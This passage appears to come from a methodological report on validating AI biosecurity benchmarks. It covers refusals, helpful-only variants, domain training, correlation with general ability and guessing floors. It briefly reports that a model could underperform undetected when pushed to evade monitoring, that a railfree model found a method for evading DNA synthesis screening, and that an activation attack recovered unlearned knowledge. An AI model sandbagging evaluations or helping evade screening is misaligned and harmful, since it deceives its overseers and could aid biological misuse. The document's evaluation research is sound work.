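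Deciding what counts as a refusal takes judgement. One of SecureBio's coding tasks asks for DNA fragments that get past the screening software of companies that sell synthetic DNA. GPT-5.5 partly or fully refused in 23% of attempts, but SecureBio found that it usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. On another task, planning a protein design project, every run contained a refusal, but many runs went on to propose an "alternative" that met many of the marking criteria. SecureBio's corrected score excludes any run that contains a refusal, so this task has no corrected score, even though the model showed some of the ability being tested.

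A refusal is visible in a model's responses, but a model that recognised a test and underperformed on purpose would fall in the low group despite having the ability being tested. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when its testers pushed it to evade their monitoring.

### Released and helpful-only scores side by side

A helpful-only version gets around the scoring problem by answering the refused questions, which reveals u. For Astra, OpenAI published scores for both versions on two tests of biological prediction:

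| Test | What the model predicts | Released | Helpful-only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP2 | How single changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Cell entry | How well bat coronaviruses enter cells through the receptors of different mammals | 0.42 | 0.45 | +0.03 |

The gaps are small and go in opposite directions. If refusals had been holding the released version back, the helpful-only version should have done better on both tests. Chance or a side effect of the retraining is a more likely explanation. OpenAI reports the higher SHP2 score in its results table, which makes sense when looking for the model's upper limit. But the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate ability, so a known-groups comparison should use both scores.

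OpenAI did not publish helpful-only scores for the four laboratory tests, where refusals affected scores far more. A helpful-only score on the tacit knowledge test would show how many of the 16 refused questions Astra could have answered.

A second pair consists of two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that SecureBio tested, one representative of the planned release and one "railfree", SecureBio's term for helpful-only. OpenAI reports the highest score SecureBio obtained from any version on each benchmark: 53.5% on VCT, 60.0% on MBCT and 68.3% on World Class Biology. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54%, 60% and 68% for the release version, so the railfree version can't have done noticeably better on any of the three.

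The versions were also close on ReproBAIT, in which an AI agent tries to rebuild a published biology tool from the paper describing it. The release version recovered 82% of the original tools' performance and the railfree version 85%. The release version refused outright to work on evading DNA screening, while the railfree version set a new record on that task and found a method that worked on most attempts. SecureBio describes the method as already known and inconvenient in practice.

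The same two models show almost no gap on World Class Biology and the widest possible gap on DNA screening, even though World Class Biology is at least as hard a test of biological knowledge. The gap depends on how suspicious the request looks, so its size does not show how well a task measures dangerous ability.

A released model under test may also differ from the product people use. Companies often run separate filters that block dangerous requests before the model answers, and OpenAI switched its filters off for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. GPT-5.4 was tested on BioTIER with such filters on, so SecureBio could not tell whether GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 was more careful. Known-groups studies should state which filters were running, just as they state whether a human group could search the web.

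### Extra training in biology

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a research model that OpenAI made by training GPT-5.5 further on life sciences data. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares it with its parent on several hazard tests and on tests of useful research work. This table shows the laboratory and knowledge tests, with scores in per cent:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
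| TroubleshootingBench | 44.1 | 53.3 | +9.2 |
| Labwork Bench (useful laboratory work) | 55.8 | 63.2 | +7.4 |
| Tacit knowledge | 78.3 | 81.1 | +2.8 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 37.3 | 36.4 | −0.9 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 53.7 | 51.2 | −2.5 |

The virology result supports the tests' validity. OpenAI did not train Rosalind specifically on virology, so its scores on a benchmark that measures virology skill should have stayed about level while its scores on tests of general laboratory work rose. A model that had only become better at answering biology questions of any kind would probably have improved on virology too.

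It would help to compare these changes with any change in general ability, as selectivity does. OpenAI describes Rosalind as comparable to GPT-5.5 outside biology but gives no scores, so nobody else can make this comparison.

OpenAI also trained Rosalind not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although it still refuses malicious requests. The comparison therefore mixes the two kinds of high group, models with refusals removed and models with added domain training. Access to Rosalind is limited to approved organisations.

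Refusals could account for the whole gain on tacit knowledge. The Rosalind card does not mention any adjustment for them. In the GPT-5.6 card a month later, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 had scored higher on this test than GPT-5.6 Terra, whose score of 84.1% counts refusals as correct. If GPT-5.5's 78.3% counts them as wrong, it refused at least roughly 6% of the questions, about twice Rosalind's gain of 2.8 points. This is only a possibility, because the two cards may differ in other ways, such as how they combine repeated answers.

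The gain on TroubleshootingBench is also uncertain. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports a score above 48.0% for GPT-5.5 on this test, compared with 44.1% in the Rosalind card, and doesn't explain the difference. Against the later figure, Rosalind's advantage is at most 5.3 points. A known-groups study has to run both models under the same conditions, and a score copied from another report may come from different ones.

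### Ability or familiarity with the questions

Domain training can raise a model's score merely by making the model familiar with a style of question. Cronbach and Meehl described this problem in terms of coaching.

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain Rosalind's gain on TroubleshootingBench, because scientists wrote the questions from protocols they had used themselves and changed several steps in any protocol that came from a publication. Familiarity with this type of question is harder to rule out, because OpenAI trained Rosalind to help with laboratory protocols and the test involves working out what went wrong in one.

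ProtocolQA also requires short written answers about faulty protocols. If Rosalind had learned only this format, its ProtocolQA score should have risen too, but it fell by 0.9 points, about one question out of 108. That counts against the familiarity explanation. It is also hard to reconcile with a real improvement in finding faults, which should have raised both scores.

ProtocolQA puts glaring errors into well-known published protocols, while TroubleshootingBench concentrates on hands-on steps such as how to break up a tissue sample. Rosalind may have learned more about hands-on work. Alternatively, ProtocolQA may not be very sensitive to improvement of any kind. GPT-5.5 Pro uses about ten times as much compute per answer as GPT-5.5 and beat it by more than five points on TroubleshootingBench, but it scored slightly lower on ProtocolQA, at 36.7%.

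The gpt-oss results also suggest that practice with a benchmark's task format has limited value. Although gpt-oss practiced finding errors that another model had planted in protocols, which is very close to what ProtocolQA requires, it did not reach the level of a strong expert.

A placebo control would better separate the two explanations. Researchers could train one copy of a model on biology text that contains no questions, and another on troubleshooting questions in the benchmark's format but about an unrelated subject, such as car engines. If the car-engine copy gained as much on the benchmark as a model trained on biology questions, the gain would have come from the format. O'Brien and colleagues ran a control of this sort, in which extra training on multiple-choice questions added only about two points.

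### When domain training makes no difference

The cybersecurity half of the gpt-oss study is the cleanest test of domain training because the released model never refused a question, so refusals could not affect the results. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system or decodes a file to find a hidden piece of text. They then tested it on professional-level challenges held out of the training, and its score rose by less than the margin of error. On five simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% without hints.

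The researchers also tried training gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger model and, separately, having it propose several next steps and choose the best. No method added more than four percentage points.

The test may be at fault. The simulated networks can't show a modest improvement, because every model scored zero on them. gpt-oss solved some of the professional challenges, so they don't have this defect.

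The training may have been too weak. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data was small and uneven, with many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. A person who practised on 264 puzzles might not get much better at professional ones either.

The model may also have been near the limit of what such training could add. Wallace and colleagues favour this explanation because most of the failures they saw had little to do with cybersecurity. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too early. Its earlier training as an agent was already extensive, so a few hundred more puzzles were unlikely to fix these problems.

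That explanation is plausible, but if a model fails mainly because it manages its time badly, its score reflects general competence at long computer tasks at least as much as knowledge of hacking. Some biology tests may similarly reflect general reasoning.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues tested whether occasional mistakes were making gpt-oss's scores understate its ability. They had the model answer the same questions many times and took the most common answer, which should cancel out such mistakes. Scores on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting did not improve, so the errors were evidently consistent across attempts.

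To find out whether the training was too weak, researchers need to measure its effect without using the benchmark they are validating. They could test both the original and trained models on held-out puzzles of the same kind and difficulty as those in the training set. If the trained model does no better on these than the original, the training failed and the null result is not evidence about the benchmark. If it does better on these but not on the professional challenges, the cause must be the benchmark or the model's limits. Repeating the experiment with a less capable model, which has more left to learn, would help distinguish between those two causes.

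## Older and newer model generations

AI companies release stronger models every few months, so researchers can compare weaker and stronger groups without retraining any models. Newer models nearly always outscore older ones on biology tests, but they are also better at mathematics, coding and most other things, which makes the result hard to interpret.

### How far scores have risen

Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released over three years on eight biology benchmarks, including the text-only questions from VCT, parts of LAB-Bench, and the biology questions in WMDP, MMLU and GPQA. The best score on the VCT questions rose more than fourfold over the period, and OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as the virologists. The best scores more than doubled on GPQA's biology questions, on ProtocolQA, and on a LAB-Bench set about DNA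 cloning.

A fourfold rise is easier from a low starting score, so Justen also measured how far a model had moved from the expert baseline towards full marks:

(model accuracy − expert accuracy) / (1 − expert accuracy)

On the full VCT, o3 scored 43.8% and the experts 22.1%, so this measure puts o3 0.217 / 0.779 = 0.28 of the way from the experts' score to a perfect score.

SecureBio has tested later models on the full VCT. The first to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, and scores have kept rising since:

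| Model | Date | VCT score | Share of virologists outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026. The model scored 56.2% on MBCT, 64.7% on HPCT and 53.2% on World Class Biology. It beat every expert on all four tests, except one person who had answered only two World Class Biology questions. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously outscored every virologist on VCT. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next model, reached about 54%.

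Open-weight models have improved too. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 40.7% on text-only VCT questions, 48.1% on HPCT and 47.4% on MBCT. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, on a model that the company Reflection announced in October 2026, compares 13 open-weight models on these tests. The best scores were 56.4% on VCT, 61% on HPCT and 59.3% on MBCT, each from a different model. The two companies used slightly different VCT questions and different settings, but those differences alone don't explain gains of 12 to 16 points.

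The newest model does not always score highest. GPT-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three ABC-Bench tasks but set no record on any. On World Class Biology, the older GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 got 56.2% and 57.2% of the questions they answered right, both above GPT-5.5. But they refused about 16% of the questions, and if refusals count as wrong, their scores fall to about 47% and 48%.

The Beam comparison has two unexplained exceptions. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest VCT score, 56.4%. Its successor GLM-5.3 scored below 52%, although it did better on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and software engineering. Kimi K3 scored 50.5%, the same as the older Kimi K2.6.

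Both exceptions could be due to chance, since the VCT subset has only 107 questions. The newer models may also have refused more often, but this can't be determined from the scores because Reflection did not count refusals separately on this test. Their developers may also have trained them on less virology.

### Why the trend is weak evidence

Newer models would also outscore older ones on almost any other hard test. Suppose the chance of this result is 99% if VCT measures virology skill and 97% if it measures something else. Seeing the result would then raise a researcher's confidence that VCT measures the skill only from 50% to 50.5%, by the same calculation as for virologists and novices.

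*Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures how closely benchmarks agree when ranking models. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. For pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for pairs in the same category. A mathematics benchmark would therefore probably separate old models from new ones about as well as a virology benchmark does.

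Comparing only models released at the same time would remove some of this effect, but release date is a crude measure of ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of which models academics choose to test, gives the example of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on the same day although Opus was clearly more capable. Researchers need to test general ability directly to find out whether a hazard benchmark measures anything beyond general progress.

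### Measuring general ability

Researchers usually derive a general-ability score from many benchmarks by principal component analysis. They give the same models a broad set of tests and put the results on a common scale, by subtracting each test's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then look for the weighted sum that varies most from model to model:

G = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here z₁ is a model's standardised score on the first test, w₁ is the weight on that test, and G is the model's general-ability score. The weights come from the data. If the tests measured unrelated abilities, no single sum would capture much of the variation.

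A single weighted sum of benchmark scores can account for much of the variation between models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that it accounted for 70.8% of the variation across 12 benchmarks and 26 chat models. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found that it accounted for about half in a newer collection of tests. The largest weights in Epoch AI's analysis were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest.

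Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general-ability scale that combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from the results of models tested on more than one of them. SecureBio used the same method to build a Bio Capabilities Index from its own tests. If someone put the two indexes on the same scale, comparing a model's positions on them would be a convenient way to find models that are unusually good or bad at biology for their general ability.

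Researchers disagree about how many separate abilities the data contain. The *ADELE technical blog* cites analyses that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in the models tested and to narrow sets of benchmarks. Tests may also overlap more than simple correlations suggest. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models in *AI Cartography* and concluded that current reporting practice underestimates how strongly benchmarks are related.

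### WMDP and general ability

Ren and colleagues wanted to know how many tests presented as measures of safety mostly measure general ability. They use "safetywashing" for the practice of passing off an improvement in ability as an improvement in safety. WMDP was among the tests they checked. They scored it in reverse, so that a higher score meant a safer model, and therefore reported negative correlations. With the usual direction restored, the correlations are:

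| Part of WMDP | With general ability | With computing used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

These correlations are very high. QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, correlated at 0.888 with the same general-ability score, and GPQA at 0.777. WMDP's biology questions therefore ranked these models by general ability about as closely as a reading test did. Training compute predicted a model's biology rank even better.

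The wide range of models inflates such figures. Ren and colleagues tested models ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, hundreds of times larger. Epoch AI warns that models that differ greatly will rank the same way on almost any benchmark, while recent models may rank differently from test to test. The general-ability score also included MMLU and a medical exam, which share some content with WMDP's biology questions.

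Ren and colleagues did not regard the correlation as a fault in WMDP. Making a model more capable worsens its safety score on this test, so a company can't use the test for safetywashing. They thought it obvious that hazardous ability would rise with general ability, so they left out the arguments for and against that they gave for most other topics.

The paper also warns of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two things differ because they have different names. The warning is about tests of truthfulness and ethics, but it applies to WMDP as well. "Hazardous knowledge" could be another name for general ability, at least when the test is used to compare ordinary models.

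### Residuals

One way to look for something specific to the hazardous subject is to predict each model's score on the hazard test from its general ability, then subtract the prediction from its actual score. The difference is called a residual. A model with a positive residual scored higher than its general ability predicts.

Five models from the Beam comparison can illustrate the calculation. The general measure here is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), taken without tools, and the biology test is World Class Biology. The straight line that best fits the five pairs of scores is

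expected biology score = 24.5 + 0.418 × HLE score

| Model | HLE | World Class Biology | Expected | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 26.7 | 37.5 | 35.7 | +1.8 |
| Beam | 36.0 | 37.9 | 39.5 | −1.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 42.3 | 37.5 | 42.2 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 43.6 | 43.4 | 42.7 | +0.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 44.1 | +3.8 |

Nemotron 3 Ultra and GLM-5.3 have the same biology score, but GLM-5.3 is much stronger in general. It is the weakest of the five models at biology relative to its general strength. HLE scores account for about half of the variation in biology scores. The other half could be specific to biology or noise.

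World Class Biology has only 96 questions, so noise could easily explain residuals of this size. A second biology test helps distinguish noise from a real weakness, because if GLM-5.3 is weak at biology for its general ability, it should score lower than expected on both tests.

Reflection gives HLE scores for eight of the 13 models. GLM-5.3 ranks third among them, but Beam (sixth) and Inkling (seventh) both beat it on VCT, with 52% and 55.5%. Kimi K3 has the best HLE score of the eight and the largest positive residual on World Class Biology, but three of the other seven beat it on VCT. Kimi K3's strength in rare biological knowledge doesn't seem to help it as much with virology.

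VCT does not rank these models in the same order as general ability. This is consistent with VCT measuring something more specific, but the evidence is weak. Unrecorded refusals could produce the same pattern. All eight models are also fairly close in general ability, so chance has more influence on their order.

HLE is a general test, but it includes biology questions, so adjusting for it also removes some of the biological knowledge that the residual is supposed to measure. A general score built without any biology questions would be better.

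### Partial correlation

Researchers can also use a partial correlation to measure how well two tests agree after removing the effect of general ability from both. Suppose the models that do better on one virology test than their general ability predicts also do better than predicted on another. General ability can't explain that agreement, so the tests probably share something narrower.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, describe a version based on ranks:

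1. Rank the models on each of the two tests and on general ability.
2. For each test, fit a line that predicts a model's rank from its general-ability rank.
3. Take the residuals from both lines and calculate the rank correlation between them.

When only the three ordinary correlations are available, a standard formula gives nearly the same answer:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁g × r₂g) / √[(1 − r₁g²)(1 − r₂g²)]

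Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two tests, and r₁g and r₂g are their correlations with general ability. The product r₁g × r₂g is the correlation the two tests would have if they shared only general ability.

WMDP's biology questions have a correlation of 0.875 with general ability, and a hypothetical virology test might have a correlation of 0.80. If general ability were all the two tests shared, they would correlate with each other at 0.875 × 0.80 = 0.70. If they actually correlated at 0.75, their partial correlation, controlling for general ability, would be only 0.05 / 0.29 = 0.17, even though 0.75 would normally look like good agreement between two tests of the same subject. If they correlated at 0.85, the partial correlation would be 0.15 / 0.29 = 0.52, a reasonable sign that they share something besides general ability.

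Estimating such figures reliably takes many models. Wang and colleagues studied tests of whether AI agents behave safely, not tests of hazardous knowledge, but the statistical problem is the same. Early on, with seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between two of their tests, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A five-model example like the one above can therefore show how the method works, but it is too small to support conclusions.

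Even a sample of around 20 models is small. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with 19, they could reliably detect only partial correlations of about 0.62 or more. A study of that size would probably miss a moderate amount of specific content shared by a hazard benchmark and another test.

Models from the same company also resemble each other, so 20 models provide less information than 20 unrelated ones would. Wang and colleagues found a partial correlation of 0.72 between two tests of compliance with harmful requests. When they allowed for the small number of companies behind the models, the plausible range for that correlation was 0.17 to 0.97.

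### What later studies add

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) applied partial correlation to biological hazards. It covered 32 language models that generated biological sequences, including toxins, and its hazard score depended on whether the sequences passed a series of checks. The score had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of a model's sequences that were valid, and adjusting for how often each model refused barely changed this correlation.

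That study removed differences in willingness between models but not differences in ability. It did not adjust for general ability, so it can't show whether the models with high scores were good at biology in particular. Part of the correlation probably also comes from the test's design, since an invalid sequence is unlikely to pass later checks for hazard.

Tests of what models choose to do give a very different result. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety score and a model's rating on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Tests of knowledge and skill, such as WMDP, are strongly linked to general ability, but not all safety tests are.

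### Models of equal general ability

A more direct approach is to compare models that have similar general ability but differ in their knowledge of the hazardous subject. The best example is data-filtered models and their unfiltered counterparts. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and its parent model are another such pair. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would be useful if Z.ai disclosed how their biology training differed.

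Matching models on the wrong score can mislead, because models that score alike on one benchmark can differ on another. In Meta's tests, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b scored almost the same on WMDP's biology questions (86.4% and 86.3%), but on the text-only VCT questions Maverick scored 27.3% and gpt-oss 40.7%. The margins of error were 7.4 and 8.3 points, or about 11 points for the difference, so the 13-point gap is probably real.

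General reasoning, rather than an extra skill in practical virology, could explain why gpt-oss outscored Maverick on VCT when the two models were matched on textbook knowledge. Meta ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning level, and Maverick has no such setting. VCT's questions about failed experiments leave more room for reasoning than four-option questions about facts. gpt-oss also led on BioLP-Bench, which asks models to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, by 25.0% to 15.9%.

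### Two readings of a high correlation

On one view, a hazard benchmark that tracks only general ability is a waste of effort. If the Epoch Capabilities Index predicts a model's score to within the margin of error, testers learn nothing by running the benchmark. A company would also have no grounds for treating a high score as a sign of hazardous knowledge in particular, because the same model would also score high on a reading test.

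The opposing view is that general ability may be what makes a model dangerous. Someone whose virus culture keeps dying needs a model that can weigh several possible causes and suggest what to check first, which takes reasoning as well as knowledge of virology. Ren and colleagues similarly treat the correlation as a sign that the potential for weaponisation grows as models become more capable. On this view, a low correlation would be more worrying for the benchmark, because it would suggest a problem with the questions if much smarter models did no better at troubleshooting virology experiments.

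The two readings are partly about different questions, namely whether the test adds information and where the danger comes from. General ability could be the main source of danger and, for that reason, make a separate hazard test redundant.

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations of the general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a developer that improves it improves all the scores. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

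Epoch AI found a second, much weaker pattern in its data, which it sees as slight evidence for the contingent world, where abilities are separate. Several Claude models were strong at tasks that require acting on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. The pattern was only borderline significant. If abilities are separate, a developer could stop training on virology without affecting a model's other abilities, and a general score would not reveal the change.

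O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are stronger evidence. Filtering lowered their scores far more on WMDP-Bio than on MMLU, so WMDP measures something besides general ability. Among ordinary models, that other part of the score varies too little to affect the ranking much, because most developers train on similar text and larger models learn more of everything.

The benchmark may therefore add little to a measure of general ability when a company releases another general-purpose model, but a great deal when someone has changed a model's biology training. A regulator who relied on general ability alone would overrate the hazard of a well-filtered model and underrate that of a weaker one trained heavily on virology. There is no comparable pair of filtered and unfiltered models for VCT, so it is less certain how much VCT measures beyond general ability.

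### What would settle it

To tell the readings apart, researchers need a measure of real usefulness that does not come from either test. Virologists could grade the laboratory plans that people produce with each model's help, or, at greater cost, researchers could record whether those people succeed at harmless laboratory tasks. They could then fit

usefulness = a + b × general ability + c × hazard score

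If b is large and c is close to zero, the help comes from general ability, and the hazard test adds nothing to a general score. If c is clearly above zero, the hazard test adds information that the general score lacks. If b is near zero and c is large, specific knowledge matters most, and general indexes would be a poor guide to the danger. If both are near zero, neither kind of test predicts the help people get.

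Ordinary models are badly suited to this study because their two scores are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.875, estimating c takes about 1 / (1 − 0.875²) = 4.3 times as many models as it would if the scores were uncorrelated. Adding more generations would not help much, since each new one tends to raise both scores.

It would be more efficient to include models whose hazard and general ability scores diverge, such as a strong model trained without virology data and a weaker one given extra virology training. If people did just as well with the strong filtered model as with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, the missing knowledge would matter little for the task, and the case that general ability is the source of danger would be much stronger. If they did worse, a benchmark that detected the missing knowledge would be worth using alongside the general score.

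## Chance scores, floors and ceilings

A benchmark separates two groups only if its questions suit their level. If the questions are too hard, both groups guess and score at the bottom of the range, called the floor. If the questions are too easy, both score close to full marks, called the ceiling. In either case, a real difference in ability can disappear from the scores, as it did when the smallest protein models, some trained with viral data and some without, ranked viral mutations.

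### Item response curves

Item response theory, a branch of psychological testing, describes each question by a curve. The curve gives the probability P that a test-taker of a certain ability answers correctly:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − b)))

The question's difficulty is b, and a sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The chance of a correct guess is c. Ability has no natural unit, so researchers usually set its mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

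On a four-option question with a = 1.5, b = 0 and c = 0.25, a model with ability −0.5 answers correctly 49% of the time and a model with ability 0.5 does so 76% of the time, a gap of 27 points. Two weaker models, at −3 and −2, differ just as much in ability, but they score 26% and 29%, less than 3 points apart. Two stronger models, at 2 and 3, score 96% and 99%, an equally small gap.

A benchmark with both easy and hard questions works over a wider range than any single question. But for a given pair of groups, questions far from their level add little except noise. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to almost 21,000 questions from seven general benchmarks. Before fitting any curves, they dropped the 8% of questions that could not separate any of the generative models because all of them had given the same answer,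 usually the right one.

Curves for VCT or WMDP would show which questions can separate a particular pair of groups, but fitting them takes many test-takers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that curves based on tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples. It suggests also using the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, where testers can see it, because marking answers only as right or wrong discards that information.

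### What blind guessing earns

The chance score depends on the answer format. In the select-all format of VCT, HPCT and MBCT, a guesser has to judge all of a question's 4 to 10 statements correctly. Someone who tosses a coin for each of k statements succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ.

| Format | Chance level |
|---|---|
| Choose one of two options | 50% |
| Choose one of four options | 25% |
| Select all that apply, 4 statements | 6.25% |
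| Select all that apply, 6 statements | 1.6% |
| Select all that apply, 8 statements | 0.4% |
| Select all that apply, 10 statements | 0.1% |

The usual correction for guessing assumes that a test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. The score is then k + (1 − k) × chance, which rearranges to

k = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores from 58.6% to 78.2% on WMDP's chemistry questions. After correction for chance, these become 45% and 71%, so the best model leads the worst by 26 points instead of 20. The correction makes tests with different formats easier to compare, but it doesn't help separate the models, because it widens the margins of error by the same factor as the gaps between scores.

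A score well below chance suggests a cause other than ignorance, such as refusals or answers that the marking software can't read. Reflection's instructions for the select-all tests included a placeholder with a dollar sign, and some models copied the sign into their answers. Reflection removed the sign before marking, since the software would otherwise have treated those answers as missing. On the chemistry questions, Reflection avoided the problem by comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the letters A to D, so every answer was one of those letters.

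Unaided novices scored 5.1% on VCT, or about three right answers out of 60. If every question had six statements, blind guessing would produce three or more right answers about 7% of the time. If every question had four, the novices would have scored below chance. They were at or very near the floor. VCT can still show that virologists are better than novices, but it can't rank the novices or show how far below the virologists they are.

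All-or-nothing marking is partly responsible. On a six-statement question, raising the share of statements judged correctly from 50% to 60% lifts the expected score from 1.6% to only 4.7%. A rise from 80% to 90% lifts it from 26% to 53%.

Partial credit can reveal differences that this floor hides. Zhang and colleagues also calculated an edit distance, the number of statements a person would have to add or remove to match the correct set. On a six-statement question, someone tossing a coin for each statement would average an edit distance of 3. Someone who judged 61% of statements correctly, the rate that would produce the novices' score, would average 2.3, and someone at the virologists' rate of 78% would average 1.3. Novices with AI help had lower edit distances than unaided novices on all three select-all tests, at every half-hourly checkpoint.

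### Answer shortcuts

The real floor is higher than chance if features of the options, such as their length, hint at the correct answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. After correction for guessing, that score would imply knowledge of 28% of the answers.

Language models can find subtler clues. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models the answer options from three general benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of 12 cases, the models significantly outscored a rule that always gives the most common answer. The best result was 58.5% on a test of everyday common sense, 33 points above that rule's score.

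The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the answers. Judging each option separately did not fully explain the scores either, so the models were probably also comparing the options. Sometimes a model could work out the missing question. In 43 cases, one model invented a question that an option could answer and then chose the right option. In 42% of these, its question meant the same as the original.

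Working out the missing question takes some knowledge of the subject, so a score without the questions overstates what someone who knows nothing about it could achieve. It is still a more realistic floor than 25%, and Balepur and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside the normal score.

O'Brien and colleagues tested three models much larger than their own on WMDP-Bio without the questions, and the models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. The researchers' own unfiltered model scored 53% with the questions. The highest scorer, Llama 3.3, has a stated knowledge cutoff before the benchmark's release, so it is unlikely to have seen the answers.

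Models that can guess the answer from the options alone don't necessarily do so when they also see the question. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a set of 820 common-sense questions to detect such guessing, and found no sign of it in 12 models that were shown both question and options. This is reassuring about rankings of capable models, but less relevant to a known-groups test, in which the low group is supposed to lack the knowledge that would make guessing unnecessary.

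### Two guess-resistant versions of WMDP-Bio

O'Brien and colleagues made two subsets of WMDP-Bio to reduce the effect of shortcuts. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three larger models had answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. If the models had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on only about 20 questions.

The table compares the unfiltered model with two filtered ones, in per cent:

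| Questions | Unfiltered | Word-list filter | Word list plus classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 53 | 40 | 41 |
| 405 guessable | 73 | 49 | 57 |
| 868 remaining | 43 | 35 | 34 |

The filtered models scored far above chance on the guessable questions, as expected if models that lack the knowledge can use shortcuts. More surprisingly, those questions also separated filtered from unfiltered models better, with a gap of at least 16 points, compared with 8 or 9 on the rest.

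If shortcuts helped all the models equally, removing the guessable questions should not have narrowed the gap. The larger models may have guessed some of these questions correctly because they knew the biology. A small model that had read the right papers would find such questions fairly easy. Removing them makes the score a purer measure of knowledge, but it also makes the test harder, which puts small models closer to the floor.

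That floor may still be above 25%. The published figures imply that the three larger models would get about 34%, 29% and 27% of the remaining questions right without seeing them. The filtered models scored 34% and 35% when shown the questions, so they may have known almost nothing about the answers. The larger models' figures are probably a little too low, because O'Brien and colleagues used those models' correct guesses to choose which questions to remove. A new model with different shortcuts might guess more of the answers correctly.

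For the 1,076 questions in the second subset, the researchers present each option to the model separately. They calculate how probable each answer is as a continuation of the question, adjust for its length, and take the most probable one as the model's choice. This rules out choosing the longest option or comparing the options for clues. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without the list of options, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option.

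In this format, the filtered models scored at about chance level. An attack that alters a model's internal activations to draw out correct answers was surprisingly effective against them on multiple-choice questions, but not when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack led the models to use general tricks for multiple-choice tests. If so, part of the apparent recovery of hazardous knowledge in such experiments comes from better test-taking.

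### Ignorant or impaired

Shortcuts also change how to interpret the scores of unlearned models. Zephyr-7B scored 29.3% on WMDP-Bio after the first unlearning method, which Li and colleagues describe as nearly random. A person who knew no biology but always picked the longest option would have scored about 17 points higher, so ignorance alone may not explain the model's score.

The filtered models are a fairer comparison than the longest-option rule, because nobody knows whether Zephyr-7B uses that rule. They are about the same size as Zephyr-7B and still score about 40%. Some of that score may come from knowledge the filter missed, but probably not much, because the models score at chance when the options are hidden.

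The unlearned model may therefore have lost both the facts and the ability to handle biological text. This is plausible because the unlearning methods disrupt the model's activations on such text.

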